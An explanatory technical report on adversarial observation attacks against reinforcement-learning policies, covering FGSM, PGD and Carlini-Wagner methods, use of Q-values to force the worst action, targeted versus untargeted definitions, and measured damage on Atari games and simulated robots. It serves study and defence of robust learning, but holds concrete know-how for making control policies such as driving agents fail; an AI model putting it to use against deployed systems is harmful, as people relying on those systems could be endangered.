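# Targeted and Untargeted Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies, and the Use of Q-Values to Choose the Wrong Action

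## Learned policies, Q-values and perturbed observations

An adversarial attack on a learned policy changes what the policy observes, usually very slightly, so that it acts badly. The policy is a neural network that maps an observation to an action, such as a move in a video game or a steering command. Reinforcement learning trains such networks by trial and error, with numerical rewards as feedback. An untargeted attack only has to change the policy's action, while a targeted attack has to bring about an action, state or behaviour that the attacker has chosen. Some of these networks also estimate how well each available action will turn out. An attacker who can read these estimates, called Q-values, can tell which action the network ranks last.

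The methods come from research on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a photograph can make a network give the wrong label. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied them to policies that play Atari games.

### States, returns and Q-values

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent receives an observation of that state and picks an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and moves to a new state. The state and the observation can differ. When Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on seven Atari games, the state was the emulator's internal memory, but the agent received only the screen. A single frame omits information such as which way a ball is travelling, so they fed the network the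 last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Papers on attacks often use s for both the state and the untampered observation.

The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, and most algorithms discount it:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. A policy π is the rule for choosing actions. For each observation, it gives either a single action or a probability for every action.

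The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows a stated policy afterwards. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) includes the policy in the notation, as Qπ(s,a). Suppose action A gives no immediate reward but leads to a position from which a competent player scores 10 on the next move, while action B gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 9 if competent play follows and 0 if the player then blunders, while B is worth 1 in both cases. Which action is worse therefore depends on the policy followed afterwards, so a Q-value means little unless that policy is stated.

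A deep Q-network (DQN) takes an observation as input and outputs one Q-value per action, between 4 and 18 of them on the games of Mnih and colleagues. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Training is based on the Bellman equation, which states that the value of an action equals the expected sum of its reward and γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. As the agent plays, it stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay memory and draws random batches from it. For each transition drawn, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s,a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′). During training, the agent sometimes takes a random action so that it also gains experience of actions with lower Q-values. A later version, from 2015, computes the target with a frozen copy of the network that is updated only periodically; as *A Survey of Reinforcement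 Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, this keeps the target from shifting with every gradient step. The learned Q-values estimate the expected return from taking an action and playing optimally afterwards, without accounting for an attacker who will interfere again on the next step.

### The attack setting

The attacker targets a trained policy, called the victim, whose weights no longer change. At each step, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the victim's observation of the state s, and the victim chooses an action based on s + δ. The budget ε caps the size of δ. The environment carries out the action from the true state s, so the perturbation does harm only through the victim's choice of action. In Pong, for example, the perturbation alters the picture of the ball but doesn't move the ball itself. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025)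 lists the environment, rewards, actions and the policy itself as other points of attack.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting a formal version, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor, and transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) that depend only on the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues add a set B(s), which contains every observation the attacker may show in place of s, and a function ν that picks one of them. For a fixed policy π, the attacker's objective is the lowest expected return:

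minimise over ν the expectation of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the victim draws each action from π(a|ν(s)) and ν(s) lies in B(s).

The lowest achievable value V(s) satisfies a recursion of its own:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) (R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′))

Here R(s,a,s′) is the reward for the transition. The false observation ŝ appears only in the policy, while the transitions and rewards use the true s. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this recursion repeatedly converges to the attacker's best result. They also give a three-state example in which the attacker shows the victim a different state from the one it is in. The policy that would be optimal without interference then earns no reward, because it picks the wrong action in every state. The attack does not affect the return of a policy that acts at random, because that policy ignores the observation.

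An attacker can run the recursion to the end for a problem with three states, but an Atari game has far too many possible screens. Most practical attacks therefore work on one decision at a time and pursue a simpler goal, such as making the victim's preferred action less likely. Changing the action does not guarantee a lower return.

The attack also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's weights and can compute gradients through the network, which measure how each output responds to a small change in each input. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights or gradients. One black-box method is to train a substitute policy on the same task, compute perturbations against it, and add them to the victim's observations.

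### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A perturbation budget needs a norm, a rule that turns the whole perturbation into one number. Carlini and Wagner (2016) define the commonly used norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input, so a budget of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of squared changes. An L2 budget lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

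An Atari input shows how the L-infinity and L2 norms differ. Its four frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 28,224 numbers, which Zhang and colleagues scale to run from 0 to 1. They set ε = 1/255 in the L-infinity norm, which is one brightness level of an 8-bit image. Changing every pixel by this amount gives a perturbation with an L2 length of √28,224 / 255, or about 0.66. An L2 limit of 0.66 would permit that perturbation, but it would also let an attacker change a single pixel by two thirds of its full range and leave the rest alone. Some experiments use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which also permits a few large alterations. Equal values of ε under different norms therefore allow different attacks. Carlini and Wagner caution that no norm measures human perception perfectly.

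### Three tools for finding δ

An attacker can look for the most harmful perturbation within a fixed budget, as in the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, or for the smallest perturbation that changes the output, as in the Carlini-Wagner method.

**The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)** takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, begin with a linear function, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If no input may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from moving every input by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output grows by εmn. Take the Atari input with ε = 1/255 and an average weight of 0.01. One pixel shifts the output by about 0.00004, and all 28,224 together shift it by about 1.1. Goodfellow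 and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the training cost J in place of the weights:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y the correct label and θ the network's weights. The step raises the loss for the correct label, which makes the attack untargeted. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on pixels between 0 and 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images after this one step.

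**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** repeats the step at a smaller size α and brings the result back inside the budget each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)))

The projection Π moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point within it. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM relies on a single linear approximation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. They studied image classifiers and measured the loss on single decisions,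 so their results provide little evidence about whether PGD finds the perturbation that most reduces a return over a whole episode.

**The Carlini-Wagner method** minimises a sum of two terms:

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

The term f falls to zero or below exactly when the network outputs the target t. The version that Carlini and Wagner settled on uses the logits Z, the raw scores a classifier computes before it turns them into probabilities:

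f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ among the labels other than t − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

At κ = 0, the method stops raising the target's logit relative to the others once it equals the highest of them, and a larger κ requires the target's logit to exceed that value by a margin. The constant c sets the trade-off between the attack's success and the size of the perturbation, and a binary search finds the smallest c for which the attack still succeeds. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the method writes the altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises over w, which can take any value. In a DQN, the Q-values can replace the logits, and f then measures how far the target action's Q-value is below the highest Q-value among the other actions.

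In Carlini and Wagner's comparison on ImageNet photographs, the choice of method mattered more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. FGSM could force some wrong label on every image, but it reached a randomly chosen label only 2% of the time and the least likely label never. An iterated version of FGSM, close to PGD, reached these targets 99% and 98% of the time. The Carlini-Wagner method always succeeded, though the largest pixel change it needed averaged 0.004 for any wrong label and 0.01 for the least likely one. It also takes more computation. The search for c used 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each, and Carlini and Wagner put the upper limit at a few minutes per image. An attacker targeting a policy needs a new perturbation at every decision, and Atari games run at 60 frames a second.

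### Why a DQN needs a softmax

All three tools follow gradients, and a DQN's choice of action has no useful gradient. The network's Q-values change smoothly with the input, but the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and almost any tiny change to the input leaves that action the same. If the choice is written as a list of probabilities, with 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the rest, the list is constant over whole regions of input space and jumps at the borders between them. Its gradient is zero inside each region and undefined at the borders. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, so it returns no perturbation where the gradient is zero.

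Huang and colleagues repaired this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the softmax concentrates probability on the top action. For Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. At T = 0.1 the first action has a probability above 99%, which is close to always choosing it, and at T = 10 the three probabilities are nearly equal. Temperature never changes the order of the actions, so a perturbation that gives a different action the highest probability also changes which action the DQN takes. Huang and colleagues used the softmax, with T = 1, only to compute perturbations. During play the victim still took the action with the highest Q-value rather than sampling from these probabilities.

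An environment supplies no correct labels, so Huang and colleagues treated the victim's preferred action, a₁, as the correct one and set J = −log p(a₁). Its gradient is then

∇J = (1/T) · ( Σ_b p(b) ∇Q(s,b) − ∇Q(s,a₁) )

A step up this gradient lowers the preferred action's Q-value relative to the probability-weighted average of all the actions' Q-values. To target a particular action, such as the one with the lowest Q-value, the attacker replaces a₁ with that action and steps down the gradient.

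The right temperature depends on the scale of the Q-values, which depends on the rewards. If the best action leads by 200 points, then at T = 1 the runner-up's probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient vanishes again. At T = 100, the runner-up's probability is large enough to give a usable gradient. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, which keeps Q-values in a moderate range. Carlini and Wagner found the same problem in classifiers whose training had inflated the logits roughly a hundredfold. Dividing the logits by T made one older attack work again, but FGSM still failed, and they could not explain why.

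An attacker can also skip the softmax and follow the gradient of the difference between two Q-values, much as the Carlini-Wagner term f uses the difference between logits. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on digits, attacks with losses of this kind found much smaller perturbations than attacks with cross-entropy, the −log p loss that Huang and colleagues used.

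## What counts as a targeted attack when decisions come in sequence

An untargeted attack on an image classifier succeeds when the network outputs any wrong label, and every wrong label lowers accuracy by the same amount. A targeted attack succeeds when the network outputs the label the attacker chose. Both definitions are clear because the classifier gives one output, but they become less clear for a policy, which makes many decisions in an episode.

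Some of a policy's wrong actions lose far more reward than others. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from an Atari shooting game. At one moment, the best action is to stay in place and shoot, which earns a bonus, while staying in place without shooting can get the agent killed. Moving aside would also be wrong, but it might lose no more than the bonus. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore measure an attack by the reward it takes away and look for the wrong action that loses the most.

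Each action also changes what the policy observes next. A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next, but a car that steers wrongly for a moment then sees a different stretch of road. It may correct the error, or it may already be heading for a barrier. Wu and colleagues point out that the harm can take several steps to appear, which makes attacks harder to design and evaluate. An attacker can exploit this delay by inducing a series of actions that are individually harmless but together lead to a dangerous situation.

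### Four goals

An attacker may want the policy to take any action other than the one it would normally choose, take a particular action, reach a particular future state, or behave in a particular way throughout the episode.

Huang and colleagues run FGSM at every step and pursue the least demanding of these goals, which is to make the policy choose any action other than the preferred one. In the shooting game, either moving aside or staying in place without shooting would count as a success.

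Lin and colleagues use the Carlini-Wagner method to find a perturbation that makes the victim take the action it ranked lowest before the perturbation. For a DQN, this is the action with the lowest Q-value.

Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack targets a future state, such as a particular screen in Ms. Pac-Man, and tries to bring the victim there within a set number of steps. They train a model to predict the screen that will follow a given series of actions. The attack samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, and samples again from a distribution fitted to those. It then computes a perturbation meant to make the victim take the first action in the resulting plan. After each step it plans again from the new state, so the attempt can still succeed if one perturbation fails. The victims reached the chosen states in more than 70%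 of attempts.

To make the victim behave in a chosen way, an attacker needs a suitable action for every state the victim meets. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, specify the behaviour with a second policy and perturb the observations so that the victim acts as that policy would. Such a policy can be hard to write down, so in *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) people compare pairs of recorded action sequences and choose the one closer to the behaviour they want. A reward model is trained on their choices and then used to train a policy, which the attacker learns to make the victim imitate.

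The goals differ in how much freedom they leave. An attacker who wants a car to reach a certain junction can accept any route, while one who wants it to drive on the wrong side of the road has to control it for the whole journey. At each decision, however, both the enchanting attack and the attack of Hussenot and colleagues try to make the victim take a specified action. The enchanting attack takes that action from a plan that leads to the chosen state, while the attack of Hussenot and colleagues takes it from the policy the victim is supposed to imitate.

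### Lowering the return

Many attackers only want the victim to do badly. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an attack that trains a network to produce perturbations to minimise the victim's expected return. This objective specifies no action, state or behaviour, so the attack resembles an untargeted one. But to achieve it, the attacker may need the victim to take a particular action at a particular moment.

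Suppose a victim can choose among three actions, which lead to returns of 10, 9 and 0. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the victim's choice, even if it only moves the victim from the first action to the second and reduces the return by 1. An attacker who wants the lowest return would have to steer the victim to the third action, which reduces the return by 10.

Lowering the victim's return may also fail to cause the harm the attacker wants. Bai and colleagues describe a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attack that lowers the return keeps the robot away from the coins but does not necessarily make it hit the bomb. If the reward counts only coins, a robot that stands still and a robot that drives into the bomb both score zero. Bai and colleagues add that an attacker will usually lack access to the rewards used to train the victim.

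A targeted attack also doesn't have to lower the return. Hussenot and colleagues used the same kind of perturbation as a hostile attacker to steer a DQN towards the choices of Rainbow, a stronger agent. The DQN's score on Space Invaders rose almost to Rainbow's average.

### Divergence from the original and divergence from a target

Schott and colleagues express the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks in two formulas. Both use a divergence D, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For an attack on observations, where the attacker shows ν(s) in place of s, the formulas become:

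Untargeted: maximise over ν the expectation over s of D( π(·|s), π(·|ν(s)) )

Targeted: minimise over ν the expectation over s of D( T, π(·|ν(s)) )

Here π(·|s) is the victim's list of action probabilities without interference, π(·|ν(s)) is the list under attack, and T is the list the attacker wants. A common choice for D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) )

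Suppose a victim chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. One perturbation changes these to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and another changes them to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The KL divergence from the original is about 1.46 in both cases, so the two perturbations score equally under the untargeted formula, even if the second action is harmless and the third is fatal. Now let T put all its probability on the third action. The divergence from T is 2.30 for the first perturbation and 0.22 for the second, so the second scores better under the targeted formula. When T contains a single action, the KL divergence is −log of that action's probability under attack, which is the same loss that targeted FGSM reduces.

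The expectation is over the states that the victim visits without an attack. An effective attack soon moves the victim into other states, where a perturbation method tuned to the usual ones may work less well. Schott and colleagues note that an attacker can instead use the states visited under the current attack and update them as the attack improves.

The two formulas compare action probabilities and don't account for what happens later. For attacks on whole episodes, Schott and colleagues define an untargeted attack as one that minimises the victim's return, and a targeted attack as one that maximises a separate reward designed by the attacker, such as a reward for crashing the vehicle that the victim controls. The two objectives are identical if the attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. In that case, the label depends on whether someone regards "make the victim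 lose" as a specific goal.

### Three classes of attack

Qiaoben and colleagues classify attacks partly by timing and partly by aim. They cover only attacks that solve an optimisation problem for each observation, such as FGSM and PGD, and leave out attacks that use a network trained to produce perturbations.

A full-time untargeted attack applies one untargeted method in every state. A selectively timed untargeted attack uses such a method to perturb the observation only in some states, for example those where the policy strongly prefers one action. A targeted attack has a target policy, and in each state the attacker looks for the perturbation that brings the victim's action probabilities closest to the target's. The attacker picks the target from the policies available to it, which might include one trained in the same environment with the rewards reversed.

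They then prove that attacking at every step can prevent the worst outcome. Their example is a grid in which a red cell gives a reward of +1 and a grey cell gives −1. Both end the episode, and all other cells give nothing. Every route to the red or grey cell passes through a green cell and leaves it by moving right. The victim plays optimally, so it moves right at the green cell on its way to the red one. An attacker who wants a return of −1 needs the victim to make the same move, because it also leads to the grey cell. But an untargeted attack at every step always makes the victim's preferred action less likely. If the victim is a DQN, which takes one action with certainty, the attack keeps it from moving right at the green cell, so it never reaches the grey cell and its return is 0 rather than −1.

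The proof shows that such an environment exists, but not how common such environments are. It also assumes that the attack changes the policy in every state. A real FGSM attack with a small budget can fail to change the action, and a failure at the green cell would let the victim through.

With selective timing, the attacker can leave the victim alone at the green cell and interfere later. Qiaoben and colleagues use a second grid to show that this may not be enough. At the decisive cell, the victim under attack can move only right or down, and the −1 lies in neither direction. The attacker can choose whether to interfere but not which wrong move follows. For other pairs of moves, Qiaoben and colleagues place the −1 in a different cell. They work through the proof for a single untargeted method and state that the result holds generally.

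### Does the targeted class contain the others?

Qiaoben and colleagues go beyond these examples to argue that, with a suitable budget and set of target policies, selectively timed attacks can produce every policy that full-time attacks can, and targeted attacks can produce every policy that either of the other classes can. Wu and colleagues repeat the three classes in their survey and treat the advantage of targeted attacks as established.

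The claim about timing is sound because an attacker who may choose when to interfere can choose every step, so full-time attacks are a special case of attacks with chosen timing.

The claim about targeted attacks rests on much stronger assumptions. The proof removes the limit on the perturbation and lets the attacker use any policy as the target. It concludes that the attacker can make the victim follow any policy, including every policy that an untargeted attack could produce. A real attacker has a budget, which is meant to rule out most of these policies. Even an unlimited perturbation cannot make a DQN take an action that it would not choose on any possible screen.

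A different argument gives the same conclusion without assuming unlimited perturbations. Suppose an untargeted attack stays within the budget and makes the victim follow some new policy. A targeted attacker could name that policy as its target, and a perfect search within the same budget would find a perturbation that produces it, since the untargeted attack already used one. The containment therefore holds for any budget, as long as the attacker may name any target and always finds the best perturbation.

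Attackers rarely meet either condition. Most have one target policy or a simple rule for picking one action per state. Suppose the budget allows perturbations that lead to the second-best action but none that lead to the worst. An untargeted attack can find the second-best action, but an attack aimed at the worst action may leave the victim taking its preferred one. The search can also fail. Hussenot and colleagues found that FGSM could stop a policy from taking its preferred action but was not precise enough to make it take a particular one.

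The experiments of Qiaoben and colleagues also show that a targeted attack is not always stronger than an untargeted one. They attacked policies for four simulated robots and averaged the returns over 50 episodes. One attack was untargeted and maximised the KL divergence from the original policy. Another, which they class as targeted, used a critic's value estimates to look for bad actions. The untargeted attack produced the lower average return on all four robots, though on one of them the gap was small compared with the variation between episodes. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the policy's average return was 5,861 without an attack, 5,071 under the critic-based attack and 1,648 under the untargeted one. Against DQNs playing Atari, with ten steps of PGD, the critic-based attack produced the lower average score on three of four games, although each average covers only five episodes.

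Qiaoben and colleagues got better results from another targeted attack, which steers the victim towards a policy trained to earn as little as possible. On Ant, it reduced the average return to −841. A targeted attack can therefore do more damage than an untargeted one, but how much damage it does depends heavily on the target.

### One attack, several labels

The literature does not apply the labels "targeted" and "untargeted" consistently. The strategically-timed attack of Lin and colleagues uses a targeted method to steer the agent to its least-preferred action, so it fits Schott and colleagues' formula for a targeted attack. But Qiaoben and colleagues list it among the selectively timed untargeted attacks because, they say, attacks of this type lead to a suboptimal action and not the worst one. The Lin in their targeted class is a different author, who wrote about teams of cooperating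 agents in 2020. Zhang and colleagues appear in both classes because their paper contains one attack of each type.

Hussenot and colleagues describe earlier attacks in general as untargeted. They cite Lin and colleagues only for a way to attack fewer states, and they call their own attack targeted because it lures an agent into consistently following a chosen policy. By that standard, an attack that forces one bad action at a critical moment is not targeted. Bai and colleagues, however, count Lin and colleagues' work among the earlier targeted attacks because its enchanting attack leads the agent to a chosen state. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) also uses "targeted" for an attack that brings the agent to a goal the attacker chooses, but this attack alters the agent's actions rather than its observations.

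Much of the disagreement comes from using "targeted" to describe both what the attacker wants from the episode and what each perturbation is meant to make the victim do. For example, the attack that steers a victim towards a policy trained to lose aims for a low return, which Schott and colleagues call untargeted for whole episodes, but it does so by matching a target policy at each step, which they call targeted.

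The rest of this report calls an attack targeted if its perturbations are designed to produce a specified action, state or behaviour, and untargeted if they are designed only to push the victim off its preferred action. An attack that uses Q-values to pick the worst action and then steers the victim towards it is therefore targeted. Either type can be used to lower the return. An attack trained on the return alone, with no specified action or state, is called return-minimising.

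| Attack | Purpose over the episode | Aim of each perturbation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM at every step | Lower the return | Any action except the preferred one | Untargeted |
| Strategically-timed attack | Lower the return | The least-preferred action | Targeted |
| Enchanting attack | Reach a chosen state | The next action in the plan | Targeted |
| Steering a DQN to play like Rainbow | Produce a chosen behaviour | The action Rainbow would take | Targeted |
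| Steering towards a policy trained to lose | Lower the return | The action probabilities of that policy | Targeted |
| Network trained to minimise the return | Lower the return | No specified action | Return-minimising |

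## Untargeted perturbations: moving the policy off its preferred action

Huang and colleagues' attack on Atari policies computes one gradient per decision. The attacker needs the victim's weights but doesn't need to know the rewards or predict what the game will do next.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a DQN is playing Pong and the ball is approaching above its paddle. The attacker feeds the true frames to the victim's network and applies a softmax to turn the Q-values into probabilities. The preferred action, "up", serves as the correct label. If its probability is 0.6, the cross-entropy loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. The attacker computes the gradient of this loss with respect to each pixel and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, as far as the budget allows. The victim then chooses its action from the altered frames, and the attacker repeats the process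 at the next decision.

Huang and colleagues also attacked policies trained with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). Both train networks that output action probabilities directly, so the attacker can skip the softmax over Q-values.

Using the preferred action as the label assumes that the victim plays well. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, describes this as assuming that the attacked policy is optimal. If the preferred action is a mistake, pushing the victim off it can improve its play. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) reports this for a weak policy in LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.05, the policy's return was 28% higher under FGSM than without an attack, though its return without an attack was low.

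### The same step under three norms

Huang and colleagues derive a perturbation for each of three norms. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and d for the number of inputs:

L-infinity: δ = ε · sign(g)

L2: δ = ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂

L1: change the inputs with the largest gradients as far as they will go, in order of size, until the changes add up to εd

The factors √d and d put the budgets on a common scale. A perturbation that changes every input by ε has an L2 norm of ε√d and an L1 norm of εd, so it uses up all three budgets exactly.

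Take an input of four pixels with ε = 0.1 and a gradient of (0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The linear approximation predicts how much each perturbation raises the loss:

| Norm | Limit | Perturbation | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.1 for each pixel | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.18 |
| L2 | Length of 0.2 | (0.16, −0.08, 0.08, 0.04) | 0.20 |
| L1 | Total of 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.32 |

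At a given ε, every perturbation within the L-infinity limit also satisfies the L2 limit, and every perturbation within the L2 limit also satisfies the L1 limit. The predicted rise is therefore at least as large for L1 as for L2, and at least as large for L2 as for L-infinity. On an Atari input with ε = 0.001, the L1 limit is about 28, which is enough to turn 28 black pixels white. In one of Huang and colleagues' Pong examples, the L1 perturbation adds a false ball below the real one, and the paddle misses.

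### Results on four Atari games in 2017

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game and each of the three algorithms, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept at most three, all scoring within 80% of the best. All the policies had the same network architecture. Each result is the average return over ten rollouts, or complete runs of the game.

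In many cases, an L-infinity perturbation with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Such a perturbation changes each pixel by at most about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered frame in that format would round it away. The attacker would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software, just before they reach the network. At equal ε, L1 perturbations lowered the return the most. Perturbations computed on a different policy also lowered the return, though usually by less.

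Policies trained with DQN were the most susceptible, especially to L-infinity perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This may be because a DQN always takes its top-ranked action, so a slight change in the ranking replaces that action completely. TRPO and A3C policies sample their actions from probabilities, which shift more gradually. However, the comparison between algorithms uses few policies, and only one A3C policy for Seaquest was good enough to include.

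### The maximal action difference attack

A policy that controls a robot usually outputs a force for each joint, so it has no list of actions that an attack could use as labels. Zhang and colleagues designed the maximal action difference (MAD) attack for such policies. It searches the allowed observations B(s) for the ŝ that maximises the KL divergence between the victim's original action distribution π(·|s) and the perturbed one π(·|ŝ).

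Many of these policies compute a mean action μ(s) and add Gaussian noise with a covariance matrix Σ that is the same in every state. The divergence then has a simple form:

KL = ½ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

The divergence measures how far the mean action moves relative to the policy's own noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on one joint and 0.5 on another, shifting the first joint's force by 0.2 adds 2 to the divergence, while the same shift on the second adds only 0.08. The attack therefore favours the joints that the policy controls most precisely. For a policy without noise, Zhang and colleagues replace Σ with the identity matrix, so the measure becomes half the squared distance between the two actions.

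FGSM cannot start this search from the true observation, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and the gradient is therefore also zero. Zhang and colleagues instead use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step and so moves the search away from that point.

MAD is untargeted because it specifies no target action. A shift that steers a car into a wall scores the same as an equal shift that steers the car away from it. The attack also needs no critic, which Zhang and colleagues wanted so that a test of a policy's robustness would not depend on the quality of value estimates.

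### What replaces the preferred action

The case for maximising a divergence comes from a theorem of Zhang and colleagues. They prove that the strongest attacker can lower the victim's expected return from any state by at most

α · (the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2 (1 + γ/(1−γ)²) · (the largest absolute reward)

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, and the maximum is over all states s and all allowed observations ŝ. If no perturbation changes the action probabilities much, no attack can do much harm. But even a large change in the probabilities may not reduce the victim's total reward.

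The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, but the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once the distance passes about 0.005. For a DQN, the distance is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes, however good or bad the new action is.

The loss that Huang and colleagues use also ignores how harmful the replacement action is. Its gradient even favours milder replacements, because it weights each alternative action by that action's own probability. At a temperature of 1, an action whose Q-value is 4 below the runner-up's gets about one fifty-fifth of the runner-up's weight. The step therefore tends to raise mainly the runner-up relative to the preferred action, and the runner-up is the least harmful replacement according to the network's Q-values. However, if the pixels have little influence on the gap between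 the top two actions, another action may overtake both.

Changing a policy's action can have little effect on its return. Zhang and colleagues attacked a policy for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, that had an average return of 4,620. MAD lowered this to 4,469, about the same as random noise within the same budget, while an attack guided by value estimates lowered it to 914. Mohan and colleagues found a similar mismatch between loss and damage on LunarLander. PGD searches for a higher loss more thoroughly than FGSM, but the DQN kept 85% of its return under PGD and 79% under FGSM.

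### Why repetition does so much damage

An attacker who perturbs every observation can ruin a policy even if most of the replacement actions are mild. The reason follows from a standard identity, the performance difference lemma, a version of which He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, use to analyse their own attack. Let V and Q be the victim's true values without interference. The return lost to an attack is then

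the expectation of Σₜ γᵗ ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ,aₜ) )

over the states and actions that occur under attack. Each replacement action costs the difference between what the victim could have expected and what it can expect after that action, and the costs add up. If every replacement costs 0.5 and γ = 0.99, one perturbation costs 0.5, while perturbing every step of a long episode costs 50.

A given mistake can also do more harm as the attack continues. In Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way while the ball is far off does almost no harm, because the victim has time to correct the error. If the attacker also disrupts the corrections, the paddle is still out of place when the ball arrives, and the next wrong move loses the point.

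In some games, only one action makes progress, so it hardly matters to the attacker which action replaces it. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road by moving up, moving down or waiting, and it can't reach the other side without moving up. Zhang and colleagues attacked a DQN at every step with ten iterations of untargeted PGD and a budget of 1/255, and its average return fell from 34 to 0. On Pong, the same attack lowered the score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. Such results depend on the game. In the grid with the green cell, blocking the preferred action at every step kept the victim away from the worst outcome.

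### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

A study by He and colleagues is the closest recent comparison with the 2017 experiment. They ran white-box FGSM against policies for the Atari game Breakout and averaged the scores over ten runs. Besides DQN, A3C and TRPO, they tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used successor to TRPO.

| Training algorithm | Score without attack | Score under FGSM |
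|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 |
| A3C | 385 | 35 |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 |
| PPO | 427 | 41 |

Each policy lost between 90% and 92% of its score, so ordinary training still gives little protection against the 2017 attack. The DQN no longer stands out, but this does not refute the earlier finding, because a budget large enough to remove about 90% of every policy's score could hide differences that appear at smaller budgets. He and colleagues also used a different game and limited the L2 norm, so comparing their percentages with these cannot show whether policies have become more or less vulnerable since 2017.

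The damage is much smaller on some other tasks. In Mohan and colleagues' tests on a simulated motorway, a DQN kept 97% of its return under FGSM, and a PPO policy lost nothing. Part of the contrast with Atari may be due to the number of inputs, which is 25 for the motorway policies and 8 for the LunarLander policies. If the average gradient per input were the same, an L-infinity budget of 0.05 on 8 inputs would shift the loss about a seventieth as much as a budget of 0.001 on an Atari screen.

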